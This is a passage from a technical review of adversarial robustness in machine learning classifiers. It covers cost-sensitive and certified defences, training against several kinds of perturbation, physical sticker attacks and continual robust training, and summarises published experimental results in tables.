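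Their detector, MalSets, applies this idea to many learned features at once and combines them with a function whose output cannot fall when any of them rises. None of five families of attack evaded it over a 30-month test period, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the design. Earlier detectors of this kind were robust but caught fewer malicious programs, and Herzog and colleagues cite one that lost about 13% of its detection rate because harmless features could no longer count as evidence that a program was safe. They report that MalSets avoids this loss and matches the best detectors on unattacked programs. The guarantee covers only additions to a program, so it does not apply to an attacker who can remove or disguise the suspicious code.

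Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested systems that detect intrusions in network traffic. An attack counted as a success only if malicious traffic passed as normal. Alatawi built the attacks on a substitute network and tried them on 15 detectors, where they succeeded 56% of the time on average. Adversarial training reduced the success rate to 25%, and an adversarially trained ensemble reduced it to 3%.

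The gains were uneven. After adversarial training, PGD succeeded 5% of the time, but an attack that estimates gradients from queries still succeeded 44% of the time. The 3% figure is also optimistic as an estimate for real attackers, because training and testing used the same eight kinds of attack. The attacks changed numerical summaries of the traffic, and the altered summaries may not correspond to traffic anyone could send. The paper's abstract gives the starting success rate as 41%, not 56%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

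### The case for a uniform defence

Outside such tasks, a defender often does not know what attackers want. A system that reads road signs may face attackers with different motives, and the attacks its owner notices may not be typical. Ehrenberg and colleagues concede that adversarial training is "safer" for a given budget, because it prepares the model for every aim. Vorobeychik adds that maximising error has proved an effective stand-in for attackers' real goals, even when they want to do more than cause errors.

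Training on a narrow range of attacks can also leave a network vulnerable to others. *REPLICANT* (2026) compares malware detectors trained on examples from two attack methods. Detectors trained on the more varied examples resisted an attacker that was absent from their training, while robustness learned from the other method generalised less well. The study varied the methods of attack, not the attackers' aims, but a defender who guesses at aims runs a similar risk.

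Attackers can also learn what the defender has assumed and choose a different target. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with VGG, an older network design. The attacker knew which group of targets strategic training had covered and attacked all the others.

| Training | Attack on same-group targets | Attack on other-group targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 46.4% | 56.8% |
| Strategic, same-group targets | 50.9% | 48.5% |
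| Strategic, other-group targets | 23.8% | 69.8% |

Training against other-group attackers gained 13.0 points when the assumption about the attacker's aim was right and lost 22.6 when the attacker exploited it. If all errors are equally harmful, the assumption has to be right about 63% of the time for the defender to break even under attack. The figure is about 65% for training against same-group attackers, but an attacker who knows the assumption can make it wrong every time.

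Errors that look harmless can also lead to harmful ones. Gmail uses a network called Magika to identify the type of each attached file and send it to a suitable malware scanner. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for a Windows program, the file goes to a scanner that doesn't specialise in malicious PDFs. Nasr and colleagues, mostly at Google and Google DeepMind, fooled Magika in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes of malicious files. They also showed that such files could get through Gmail's entire detection system. After they and Google's engineers installed a defence, even an attacker with large resources needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

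Magika's designers released it as open-source software and never claimed that it could resist attacks. Someone who builds a general component cannot foresee every system that will use it, so they cannot fill in a reliable cost matrix. Even if the designers had known everything about Gmail, the right matrix for malicious files might be close to uniform, since any unsuitable scanner could miss them.

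Finally, only a uniform defence could rule out all harm, by leaving no errors, without an assumption about aims or costs.

### Weighing the two approaches

A uniform defence also depends on assumptions. Ehrenberg and colleagues point out that adversarial training commits the defender to a distance measure and a budget, and may not protect against larger or different changes. Assuming something about the attacker's aims adds another way to be wrong, but the defender is already guessing at the attacker's abilities.

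The losses also look different when some errors do more harm than others. Suppose that on CIFAR-10 a same-group error does 1 unit of harm and an other-group error does 2, and that an attacker who knows the defence picks whichever kind of target causes more harm overall. In the table above, the network trained against other-group attackers makes errors on 30.2% of pictures under an other-group attack and 76.2% under a same-group attack. This is about 60 or 76 units of harm per 100 pictures, so the attacker chooses same-group targets. For the adversarially trained network, the harm is about 86 units under an other-group attack and 54 under a same-group attack, so the attacker chooses other-group targets. Strategic training therefore limits the harm to 76 units instead of 86, even though the attacker avoids the targets that the network was trained against.

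This calculation is rough because it treats every error under an attack as the kind the attacker wanted. On these figures, strategic training is better once other-group errors do about 1.8 times as much harm. The defender then has to estimate how much harm each kind of error does, which may be easier than estimating what unknown attackers want. But if the harm estimates are wrong, the defence leaves open errors that do real damage, as an uninformed designer might have done with Magika.

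Strategic training can do worse than adversarial training when attackers prefer some targets to others. Ehrenberg and colleagues gave each attacker two targets per class, one easy to reach and one hard. The attacker tries the preferred target first and the other only if that fails. When attackers preferred the easy target, every version of strategic training beat adversarial training, by 1.3 to 4.0 points. When they preferred the hard one, adversarial training scored 59.6% and three of the four strategic versions scored between 54.7% and 57.4%, even though they had trained against this attacker. An attacker might face this situation with a stop sign that is hard to pass off as a speed limit sign but dangerous if the attack succeeds.

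The fourth version, which tried the attacker's targets first and used an untargeted attack on any picture where they failed, reached 60.6%. Against a full adversary it scored 43.3%, compared with 47.9% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher. A defender who is unsure of the attacker's aims could reasonably start with this mixture, since it loses less than five points if the assumed aims are wrong. But its advantage was only one point when they were right, so the case for departing from uniform training is stronger in tasks such as malware detection, where the attacker only wants malware to be classified as benign.

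## Certifying only the costly errors

Tests against an attacker with a known aim cannot rule out a better attack, but a certificate can, and it can cover only the errors that matter. To prove that a stop sign will never be classified as a speed limit sign, one only has to show that "stop" always scores higher than "speed limit", regardless of the score for "yield". This narrower guarantee holds for more images and larger perturbation budgets than a guarantee that the classification will never change.

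### A separate bound for each wrong answer

Convex relaxation already gives a lower bound on the true class's lead over each wrong class, and the uniform method requires all these bounds to be positive. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Xiao Zhang and David Evans keep the bounds but train only on those for errors that have a cost. For a picture of class y, their loss is

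−log p_y + α × log(1 + Σ C_yj × exp(−J_j)).

J_j is the lower bound on the lead over class j, C_yj is the entry in the cost matrix, and the sum runs over the costly wrong classes. The weight α balances clean accuracy against protection. Zhang and Evans average the second term within each class and then add the averages, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

Suppose a stop sign's lead is at least 0.5 over "yield" and at least −0.2 over "speed limit". The method can rule out the first error but not the second. With costs of 4 and 10, "yield" contributes 2.4 to the sum and "speed limit" contributes 12.2, so training puts about five times as much weight on widening the lead over "speed limit". With equal costs, it would put only twice as much. If mistaking the sign for "yield" had a cost of zero, that error would not affect training.

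In Luo and colleagues' loss, a dangerous error had little effect unless the training attack made it likely. Zhang and Evans avoid this problem because each of their bounds covers every change within the budget, including changes that PGD would never generate.

They use two measures of success. When each error either matters or doesn't, they use cost-sensitive robust error, which is the share of pictures for which the method fails to rule out at least one costly error, counting only classes that have costly errors. For graded harms they use robust cost, which here adds up the costs of all the errors that the method cannot rule out. A stop sign that could be misread as either of the other two signs adds 4 + 10 = 14, although an attacker can cause only one of these errors at a time, so robust cost can overstate the harm from a single attack.

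### Large gains for one pair, smaller gains for many

Zhang and Evans first trained a small MNIST network with the uniform method, at an L∞ budget of 0.2. The network misclassified 3.39% of unaltered digits, and the method could not certify 13.80%. The risk varied greatly between pairs of digits. The method could not rule out an attack that made the network read a 1 as a 9 for only 0.26% of ones, compared with about 10% of nines that might be read as a 4.

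They then trained a new network for each choice of costly errors. The table gives the cost-sensitive robust error of the uniform network and of the network trained for that task. The budget for CIFAR-10 was 2/255.

| Costly errors | Pairs | Uniform training | Cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 0 as 2 | 1 | 0.92% | 0.31% |
| MNIST: 4 as 9 | 1 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| MNIST: any error on an 8 | 9 | 22.28% | 5.75% |
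| MNIST: the ten most vulnerable pairs | 10 | 11.14% | 7.02% |
| MNIST: any error on an even digit | 45 | 13.13% | 9.44% |
| CIFAR-10: frog as bird | 1 | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10: any error on a dog | 9 | 57.20% | 28.90% |
| CIFAR-10: any vehicle as an animal | 24 | 12.07% | 8.00% |

Of the 982 fours in the test set, the uniform network left 99 open to being misclassified as nines, and the cost-sensitive network left 10. Clean error also fell slightly, to 3.00%. When all errors on even digits counted, the improvement was only 28%. Training to protect one pair of digits can sacrifice robustness on the other 89 pairs, but protecting the 45 pairs that start from an even digit leaves much less to sacrifice. Zhang and Evans do not report how vulnerable the unprotected pairs became in these tests.

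The comparison also favours the new method somewhat. Zhang and Evans tuned α for each task, choosing the network with the lowest cost-sensitive robust error among those with a clean error below 4% on MNIST or 35% on CIFAR-10. The uniform method had no such weight, and a version with an adjustable α would have been a better baseline.

To test graded costs, they imagined a forger who alters the digits on a cheque and gains more from larger increases. The cost was the square of the increase, so changing 8 to 9 cost 1 and changing 1 to 9 cost 64. Robust cost fell from 2.245 with uniform training to 0.947, with almost the same clean error. On CIFAR-10, they made misclassifying a vehicle as an animal ten times as costly as misclassifying it as another vehicle, and robust cost fell from 4.183 to 3.095.

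Another test added a cost of 0.1 for changing a digit to a smaller one and included two networks trained without protection against attacks.

| MNIST network | Average cost without an attack | Robust cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.054 | 85.197 |
| Ordinary training with costs | 0.016 | 85.197 |
| Uniform certified training | 0.252 | 1.982 |
| Cost-sensitive certified training | 0.060 | 0.915 |

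The first two networks both had a robust cost of 85.197, the highest possible in this test, because the method could not rule out a single costly error for either. Adding costs to ordinary training made costly mistakes rarer on unaltered digits but provided no guarantee against an attacker. Uniform certified training provided guarantees but made mistakes on unaltered digits almost five times as costly. The cost-sensitive version removed most of that increase.

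### A longer radius when fewer errors matter

Zhang and Evans acknowledge that their method works only for "toy models", because convex relaxation is too slow for large networks. Xin and colleagues instead use randomised smoothing, which works with large networks. The standard radius compares the top label with the runner-up, but theirs compares it with the costly labels only, in one of two ways:

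- groupwise radius = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_y) − Φ⁻¹(p_c)], where p_c is the highest probability of any costly label;
- pairwise radius for label j = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_y) − Φ⁻¹(p_j)].

Unlike the pairwise radius, which rules out a single error, the groupwise radius rules out a set of errors. It is never smaller than the standard radius, and equals it when every wrong answer is costly.

The yield sign in the earlier example had probabilities of 0.70 for "yield", 0.25 for "stop" and 0.05 for "speed limit", with σ = 0.5. Its standard radius was about 0.30. If only "speed limit" is costly, the new radius is

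0.25 × (0.524 + 1.645) ≈ 0.54.

An attacker who makes a change of 0.4 could still turn the answer into "stop". The larger radius guarantees only that "speed limit" cannot win the vote, because "yield" will have more votes than it within that radius. The driver might stop unnecessarily, but the certificate rules out the more dangerous mistake.

Pairwise radii also give a certified version of robust cost, which adds up the costs of all errors whose radius is smaller than the budget. In the cost matrix given earlier, mistaking a yield sign for a stop sign costs 1 and mistaking it for a speed limit sign costs 6. At a budget of 0.4, the pairwise radii of 0.30 and 0.54 rule out the second error but not the first, so the yield sign adds 1. The standard certificate rules out neither error at that budget, so the sign would add 7.

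### Allowing for sampling error

Standard smoothing uses noisy copies of the input to estimate only the top label's probability, then assigns all the remaining probability to the runner-up. This would lose the benefit of the new radius, since most of that remainder may belong to a harmless label.

Xin, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Provably Robust Cost-Sensitive Learning via Randomized Smoothing*, an earlier version of the same work, therefore bound both probabilities. If α is now the accepted chance of a false certificate, the steps are:

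1. Find a lower bound on the top label's probability that fails with a chance of at most α/2.
2. Find an upper bound for each costly label. With n costly labels, each bound may fail with a chance of α/(2n), because no one knows in advance which of them is the most likely.
3. Compute the groupwise radius from the lower bound and the largest of the upper bounds.
4. Compute the standard radius as well, and report whichever is longer.

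If 100,000 copies of the yield sign split in exact proportion to the probabilities and α is 0.1%, the radius shrinks only from 0.54 to about 0.53.

The fourth step helps when the runner-up is costly and takes nearly all the remaining votes, because the standard method then uses its whole error allowance on one bound. For pictures of cats in CIFAR-10, the standard method gave the larger radius in 0.9% of cases with one costly label and 22.1% with nine. Each radius has its own chance of being wrong, so reporting the larger one can raise the overall chance of a false certificate from α to as much as 1.5α. A user can correct for this by starting with a smaller α.

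Sampling still takes a lot of computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes a substitute for smoothing certificates that takes less, but it does not address cases where some errors are more harmful than others. A limited search for work from late 2025 and 2026 found no direct successor to Xin and colleagues' method.

### Training for the longer radius

The simplest way to train a smoothed classifier for unequal costs is to multiply the loss on pictures from the sensitive class by a constant, such as 1.1 or 1.2. Xin and colleagues compare this reweighting with a method of their own, which adapts MACER, a uniform method that lengthens the certified radius directly. Both use a margin loss,

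M(r) = u − r if the radius r lies between l and u, and 0 otherwise.

Every picture in this range gets the same push towards a longer radius, and pictures outside it get none. The full objective adds three terms:

- cross-entropy on all pictures, to keep the network accurate;
- the margin loss on the standard radius of all pictures, with a range from 0 to 4;
- the margin loss on the cost-sensitive radius of pictures from sensitive classes, with a range from −16 to 16.

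A negative radius means the model currently predicts a costly label. The third term includes such pictures, so training is aimed at correcting costly errors as well as protecting answers that are already safe. Because the upper limit is higher, training also continues to lengthen radii in the sensitive classes after it has stopped for other pictures.

### Separating the two sources of improvement

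In the main single-pair test on CIFAR-10, the only costly error was mistaking a cat for a dog. The noise level σ and the L2 budget were both 0.5. Xin and colleagues report a certified robustness of 92.4% for their method, compared with 50.4% to 58.0% for uniform methods and 80.4% for the best reweighted method.

Part of this improvement comes from the weaker requirement of certifying only the costly errors. The 2023 version lets us separate this part from the rest because it gives results for the same networks under both certificates. It tested fewer methods, so its best reweighted network has a lower score.

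| Training | Clean accuracy, all classes | Cats certified with the standard radius | Cats certified against "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 65.4% | 22.7% | 50.4% |
| MACER | 64.7% | 33.6% | 54.3% |
| Random noise, reweighted | 64.2% | 48.4% | 72.3% |
| Margin loss with costs | 67.3% | 44.1% | 92.4% |

For the network trained with random noise, the narrower certificate adds 27.7 points without any retraining. Training with the margin loss adds another 42.0. Under the standard certificate, the same training adds only 21.4 points, and the reweighted network does better. The new training therefore mostly makes the network less likely to answer "dog", and does not protect cats much better against errors in general.

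It is also unclear how many of the protected cats the network recognises as cats. The 2023 definition allows any answer that isn't costly, so a cat mistaken for a frog can count as safe from "dog". The 2025 definition gives a misclassified picture a radius of zero, but the reported figure is the same 92.4%.

When every error on a cat is costly, the groupwise and standard radii are equal, and almost all the improvement must come from training. Certified robustness was 22.3% with random noise, 27.3% with MACER, 50.6% with reweighting and 62.8% with the margin loss. Protecting birds and deer at the same time was harder. Certified robustness was 29.3% with random noise, 34.8% with reweighting and 46.1% with the margin loss.

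These classes had a lot of room for improvement. Xin and colleagues describe cat to dog as a common and challenging confusion, and cats were also the weakest class in Zhi and colleagues' experiments. The gain was much smaller for an easier pair in Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Random noise already certified 88.5% of petrol pumps against being mistaken for churches, and the margin loss raised this to 93.8%. Other dangerous pairs may therefore not improve by 40 points.

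The method also works on the full ImageNet dataset. When errors on street signs were costly, it certified 84% of them, compared with 52% to 70% for uniform methods and 70% to 78% for reweighted ones. Clean accuracy was 53.4%, about five points below the best uniform network. For traffic lights, one reweighted method did slightly better, at 78% against 76%. ImageNet's standard validation set has only 50 pictures per class, so this two-point difference means little.

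Smoothing also allowed larger budgets than convex relaxation. Xin and colleagues adapted Zhang and Evans's method to L2 changes and tested it on the cat-to-dog pair. The adapted method certified 94.4% of cats, but at half the budget and with an overall clean accuracy of 48.0%. It ran out of memory at the full budget.

### What happens to the dogs

This protection can increase errors on other classes, and overall accuracy hides much of that increase. When every error on a cat was treated as costly, the network misclassified 11.1% of unaltered cats with the margin loss, compared with 40.1% with MACER. But the share of unaltered dogs that it called cats rose from 13.6% to 44.3%. Other errors on dogs fell from 17.4% to 9.2%, but the total share of dogs misclassified still rose from 31.0% to 53.5%.

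The network had become much more likely to answer "cat". This protects cats for the same reason that raising more alarms makes a malware detector harder to evade. Xin and colleagues consider the extra errors acceptable because the cost matrix assigns them a value of zero. In a real application, false alarms usually do some harm, and training with a matrix of zeros and ones would not account for it.

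The weight on the margin terms controls the trade-off between certified robustness and overall accuracy. When Xin and colleagues raised it from 1 to 6, certified robustness on cats rose from 22% to 81%, while overall accuracy fell from 69% to 58%. They chose a weight of 3, which gave 51% certified robustness on cats and 67% overall accuracy.

### Skin lesions

HAM10k is the only dataset in these experiments where the costs correspond to a recognised harm. Several of its seven classes are small, so Xin and colleagues merged all seven into two, benign and malignant. They assigned a cost of 10 to calling a malignant lesion benign and 1 to the reverse error. Their method certified 34.4% of malignant lesions, compared with 21.1% for the best uniform method. With only two classes, the cost-sensitive radius is the same as the standard one, so this gain comes entirely from training.

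The budget was again an L2 distance of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 299-by-299-pixel picture, moves each colour value by only a quarter of one level out of 255. Even so, almost two-thirds of malignant lesions had no certificate, including any that the network called benign without an attack.

Reweighting was also competitive on this dataset. In the 2023 version, which did not penalise false alarms, a reweighted network certified 2.4 percentage points more of the malignant lesions than a network trained with the margin loss, but its overall accuracy was lower (78.4% against 83.1%).

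Those accuracies are less impressive than they look, because most of the lesions are benign. The paper lists dermatofibroma twice, and the entry with 1,113 images is evidently melanoma. If the malignant group consists of these images and the 514 of basal cell carcinoma, it makes up about 16% of the dataset, and a system that always answered "benign" would be right 84% of the time.

A rough calculation suggests that the guarantee is still weak for the costs the network was given. If the test set has the same mix, the 65.6% of malignant lesions without a certificate could cost up to about 1.07 per picture, at 10 for each one missed, before counting false alarms. Always answering "malignant" would cost about 0.84 per picture, and no attacker could change the answer. This would be useless to a doctor, but a defence designed for these costs should at least guarantee a cost below 0.84. Choosing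 the answer with the lowest expected cost, as Hartnett and colleagues did, might help without further training, though the certificate would then have to cover that decision rule.

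## Attacks that change the input in other ways

Cost matrices, attackers' aims and cost-sensitive certificates all distinguish attacks by the wrong answer they produce, but attacks also differ in how they alter the input. Researchers usually fix one set of allowed changes, such as an L∞ budget of 8/255, and assume that a network that resists those will also resist others, such as stickers, rotations or colour shifts.

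### A box and a ball

Suppose pictures have only two pixels, so that each picture is a point on a plane, and both pixels in a picture of a stop sign have a value of 0.50. An L∞ budget of 0.03 allows any point in a square around the sign, from 0.47 to 0.53 in each direction. An L2 budget of 0.05 allows any point in a circle of radius 0.05, which contains the square because the square's corners are 0.042 from the centre. If the network classifies a picture as "yield" when the first pixel is above 0.54 and as "stop" otherwise, no change within the square affects the result. But an attacker with the L2 budget can change it to "yield" by raising the first pixel to 0.55.

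In a full-sized picture, L2 and L∞ budgets each allow some changes that the other rules out. Small changes to every colour value can stay within an L∞ budget of 0.03 but add up to far more than a typical L2 budget allows. With an L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can change a single value by 0.5, about 17 times as far as that L∞ budget allows. Many studies add a third measure, the L1 distance, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. An L1 budget of 12 lets the attacker turn twelve colour values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone. An L∞ budget large enough to include all of these changes would also allow every possible picture, so raising the L∞ budget cannot solve the problem.

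### Two kinds of change that no classifier can resist

Resisting one kind of change can make it impossible to resist another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* for a simple invented task with two classes. Each input has one strong feature, which is 1 or −1 and usually matches the class, and many faint features that each lean slightly towards the class. For example, 10,000 faint features might each average 0.02 in the first class and −0.02 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages 200 or −200, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class about 98% of the time.

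An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.04 can shift every faint feature enough to make it look like the other class, but can hardly affect the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature, but can change the sum of the faint ones by at most 2. A classifier can resist the L∞ attacker by relying on the strong feature, or the L1 attacker by relying on the faint ones.

A classifier cannot resist both attacks. After the L∞ attack, an input from the first class has a strong feature typical of the first class and faint features typical of the second. An input from the second class has exactly the same mixture after the L1 attack. No classifier can tell these two groups apart, so its accuracies against the two attacks add up to at most 100%, and their average is no better than guessing. Tramèr and Boneh prove a nearly identical result for L∞ changes and small rotations.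 They caution that their invented data are much simpler than real pictures, and the conflicts they measured on real pictures were milder.

### Training on several sets at once

Tramèr and Boneh extend adversarial training by attacking each training picture once for every set of allowed changes. Their "max" method trains on the attacked version with the highest loss, and their "average" method trains on all the versions.

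Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, object that each of these attacks searches only its own set and makes no use of the others. Their method, multi steepest descent, builds a single attack from all the sets:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered picture.
2. For each set, take the step that suits its distance measure, then project the result back into that set.
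3. Keep whichever result has the highest loss, and start the next step from there.

The steps can differ greatly. The four-pixel classifier described earlier had a gradient of (−0.80, 0.40, −1.20, 0.80). An L∞ step moves all four pixels by the same amount, an L2 step moves each in proportion to its gradient, and a pure L1 step moves only the third pixel, where the gradient is steepest. The final change always lies within one of the sets, but the search may have passed through several of them.

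Maini and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0.03 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. Union accuracy is the share of pictures that the model still classifies correctly under every attack from every set.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
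| L1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Training against L∞ changes gave useful protection against L2 changes but little against L1 changes. The L1-only network is weak even against L1 attacks, because its training made it resistant to PGD but not to attacks that rely only on the network's answers. The max method trains on the worst case, so in theory it should give the best union accuracy. It did worse than averaging here, but better on MNIST. Multi steepest descent was best on both datasets, with a union accuracy of 58.4% on MNIST compared with 42.1% for max. These figures come from the first 1,000 test images.

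### What each set loses

Tramèr and Boneh measured how much accuracy a network loses on one kind of change when it is also trained on another. The table compares networks trained on a single kind with networks trained on both using the max method. The rotation attacks turn a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels.

| Dataset and pair | Kind of change tested | Trained on it alone | Trained on both | Loss |
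|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and L1 | L∞, 4/255 | 71.0% | 65.7% | 5.3 points |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and L1 | L1, 7.8 | 66.2% | 62.5% | 3.7 points |
| MNIST, L∞ and rotation | L∞, 0.3 | 91.4% | 89.6% | 1.8 points |
| MNIST, L∞ and rotation | Rotation | 94.6% | 85.6% | 9.0 points |

These losses are small compared with the gains. The CIFAR-10 network trained only on L∞ changes had a union accuracy of 16.4% over L∞ and L1, and training on both raised it to 61.1%. Training on an additional set of changes does not always reduce accuracy on the others. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, the network trained on all three sets resisted L2 changes better than the one trained on L2 changes alone.

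*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) briefly fine-tuned an L∞-robust CIFAR-10 network on each of 21 attacks and recorded how its accuracy changed under all of them. The changes added up to −0.355, which the paper presents as evidence of conflict. But if that sum covers all 441 pairs of training and test attacks and accuracy is measured from 0 to 1, the average change is a loss of less than 0.1 percentage points, so gains and losses nearly cancel.

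Training on several sets failed more seriously on MNIST, where Tramèr and Boneh combined L∞, L2 and L1 changes and reached a union accuracy of only about 52%. Masked gradients were part of the cause. Most MNIST pixels are black, and a network can resist L∞ changes of up to 0.3 by ignoring pixel values below 0.3. An L2 attacker can push a few pixels past that threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so PGD has no information about which pixels to change. The network trained only on L∞ changes therefore seemed to resist L2 attacks, with 78.1% accuracy under PGD, but its accuracy fell to 14.0% under an attack that needed no gradients.

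An attacker can also mix two kinds of change, for example half the allowed rotation with half the L∞ budget. For networks that had trained on both kinds separately, such mixtures lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing L∞ with L1 changes lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

### Cheaper versions

The max and average methods need more computation as the number of sets grows, because they run a separate attack on every picture for each set. Picking one set at random for each batch of pictures takes less computation. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses this kind of training loop. Croce and Hein refined the idea in 2022 by choosing each attack in proportion to the network's recent errors under it.

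*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) compares the max method with random choice on CIFAR-10 for four kinds of change. These are L2 changes, L∞ changes, StAdv (which shifts parts of the picture slightly) and ReColor (which alters its colours). The max method took 61 hours and reached a union accuracy of 37.4%, while random choice took 13 hours and reached 30.8%.

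Some newer methods change the network instead. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several expert networks in a mixture that depends on the picture. It reports a union accuracy over L∞, L2 and L1 changes of 18.23% on CIFAR-100, against 15.21% for multi steepest descent. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the figures are 39.65% and 35.84%. Union accuracies from different studies are comparable only if the budgets match. *S2O* (2026), for example, tests one method on CIFAR-10 at two combinations of budgets, one with an L∞ budget of 2/255 and the other with 8/255.

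### Stickers, glasses and patches

An attacker who wants to fool a car cannot change every pixel its camera records, but can put stickers on a sign. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019), Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik tested whether the usual defences help against such attacks. They simulated stickers on digital pictures of 40 stop signs, using the same sticker positions as the 2017 experiment on road signs. The attack could use any colours within those positions and succeeded if the network gave any wrong answer.

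Most of the adversarially trained networks did at best slightly better than an undefended one. The table gives results for the best version of each defence after 1,000 attack steps.

| Defence | All signs, no attack | Stop signs with stickers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 25% |
| Adversarial training, L∞ | 97.0% | 42.5% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.2% | 62.5% |
| Rectangle training, full search | 92.5% | 90.5% |
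| Rectangle training, faster search | 95.8% | 84% |

Adversarial training had worked against the L∞ changes it was meant for. Under changes of 8/255, the network in the table classified 86.8% of signs correctly, compared with 24.7% for the undefended one. Wu and colleagues conclude that the training used the wrong kind of change, because stickers alter a few pixels by a large amount, whereas L∞ attacks alter every pixel slightly.

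Their own defence trains on pictures with one adversarial rectangle covering about 5% of a sign. For each picture, the attack slides a grey rectangle across the image to find the position that raises the loss most, then uses PGD to fill the rectangle with the most harmful pattern. The faster version uses the gradient to pick ten promising positions and tries only those.

Although the training used only rectangles, it also protected a face-recognition network against patterned glasses frames and masks of other shapes. In another test on faces, an attacker added a square patch to make the network name a particular person. With a patch covering 10% of the picture, accuracy was 97.8% after rectangle training, 36.3% with smoothing and 34.4% after adversarial training. The undefended network scored 41.2%, so both of the usual defences made it slightly more vulnerable. Rectangle training worked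 poorly against patches much larger than those used in training, and accuracy fell to 24.2% when the patch covered a quarter of the picture.

The stop-sign result is less precise than it looks, because each sign accounts for 2.5 percentage points of accuracy and Wu and colleagues report the best settings for each defence. With the same square but different numbers of PGD steps, accuracy ranged from 79% to 88.5%, still well above the figure for smoothing. The simulation also ignores printing and viewing angle, which would make a real attack harder.

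Rectangle training, in turn, protects poorly against L∞ changes. When these changes were 8/255, the rectangle-trained sign networks scored between 39% and 47%, about half the accuracy of the adversarially trained one. The rectangle-trained face networks did no better than an undefended network.

### Changes that nobody foresaw

Defenders cannot train on a kind of attack that no one has invented, but they can train with a perceptual distance instead of a pixel distance. A perceptual distance compares how strongly two pictures activate the internal features of a neural network. A small shift of the whole picture can change many pixels a lot but leave these features similar, so a single limit on perceptual distance can cover many kinds of change. Dai and colleagues count such training among the defences meant for unforeseen attacks, but cite earlier work in which these defences did not achieve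 high robustness across attacks.

MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark, tests 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Talluri reports that average robustness had improved, but the models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the most damaging attack.

Dai and colleagues found a similar gap with 12 attacks, eight of them from a benchmark of unforeseen attacks that includes simulated snow, wood grain and kaleidoscope patterns. A CIFAR-10 network trained only on L∞ changes averaged 48.7% accuracy across the 12. Its accuracy was 75.9% against Glitch but 6.3% against StAdv, and it classified only 1.3% of pictures correctly under all 12 attacks.

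Their remedy is a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's scores. They prove that the difference in loss between two attacks is at most

M × (average of d₁ + d₂) + a sampling error,

where d₁ and d₂ are the furthest that each attack can move the scores for a picture, and M limits how quickly the loss can change with the scores. If neither attack can move the scores far, a network that resists one should resist the other almost as well. But training can only reduce the movement under attacks it knows, so the proof does not guarantee anything about an unforeseen one.

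In practice the penalty helped, but not enough. The most effective version for the L∞-trained network measured how far the scores moved under random noise instead of an attack. It raised accuracy against StAdv from 6.3% to 42.3%. The share of pictures classified correctly under all 12 attacks rose from 1.3% to 8.4%, still below the 10% expected from guessing at random among ten classes. Accuracy fell from 51.0% to 40.6% against L∞ changes and from 85.5% to 78.0% on unaltered pictures.

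### Updating a network as attacks appear

If no network can resist every future attack, a network's owner can update it when a new attack appears. Dai and colleagues call this continual robust training. The network must have some resistance to attacks that nobody has studied yet, recover quickly once a new attack is known, and keep its resistance to older attacks.

The experiments started with a CIFAR-10 network trained on L2 changes, then introduced StAdv, L∞ and ReColor attacks one at a time, with a short round of fine-tuning for each. The penalty here uses an attack to find the largest change in the scores. The total hours are sums of the reported training times for each stage.

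| Attacks used in each update | L2 accuracy after the first update | Final union accuracy | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 45.5% | 2.5% | 16.1 |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 62.2% | 19.2% | 27.9 |
| One per batch, chosen by error rate | 57.9% | 29.4% | 15.7 |
| One per batch, chosen by error rate, with penalty | 59.2% | 34.9% | 26.9 |
| Worst of all known attacks | 57.1% | 36.0% | 26.8 |

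Before the first update, L2 accuracy was about 70%. Training only on the newest attack made the network less robust to older ones. The penalty reduced this effect, but continuing to train on the old attacks helped more.

The last two rows weaken the case for the penalty. Training on the worst of all known attacks without the penalty took the same total time and gave a slightly higher union accuracy. The penalty doubled the initial training time but cut the final update from 8.5 hours to 3.4, which matters if attackers are exploiting a weakness in the meantime. It also gave more protection before the updates. The initial network trained with the penalty scored 48.2% against StAdv, an attack it had never seen, compared with 2.1% without it.

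Retraining from scratch with the max method gave the highest union accuracy, 37.4%, but took more than twice as long as either alternative. Retraining also beat updating on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, so it may be the better choice for an owner who can wait.

### What attackers change and what they want

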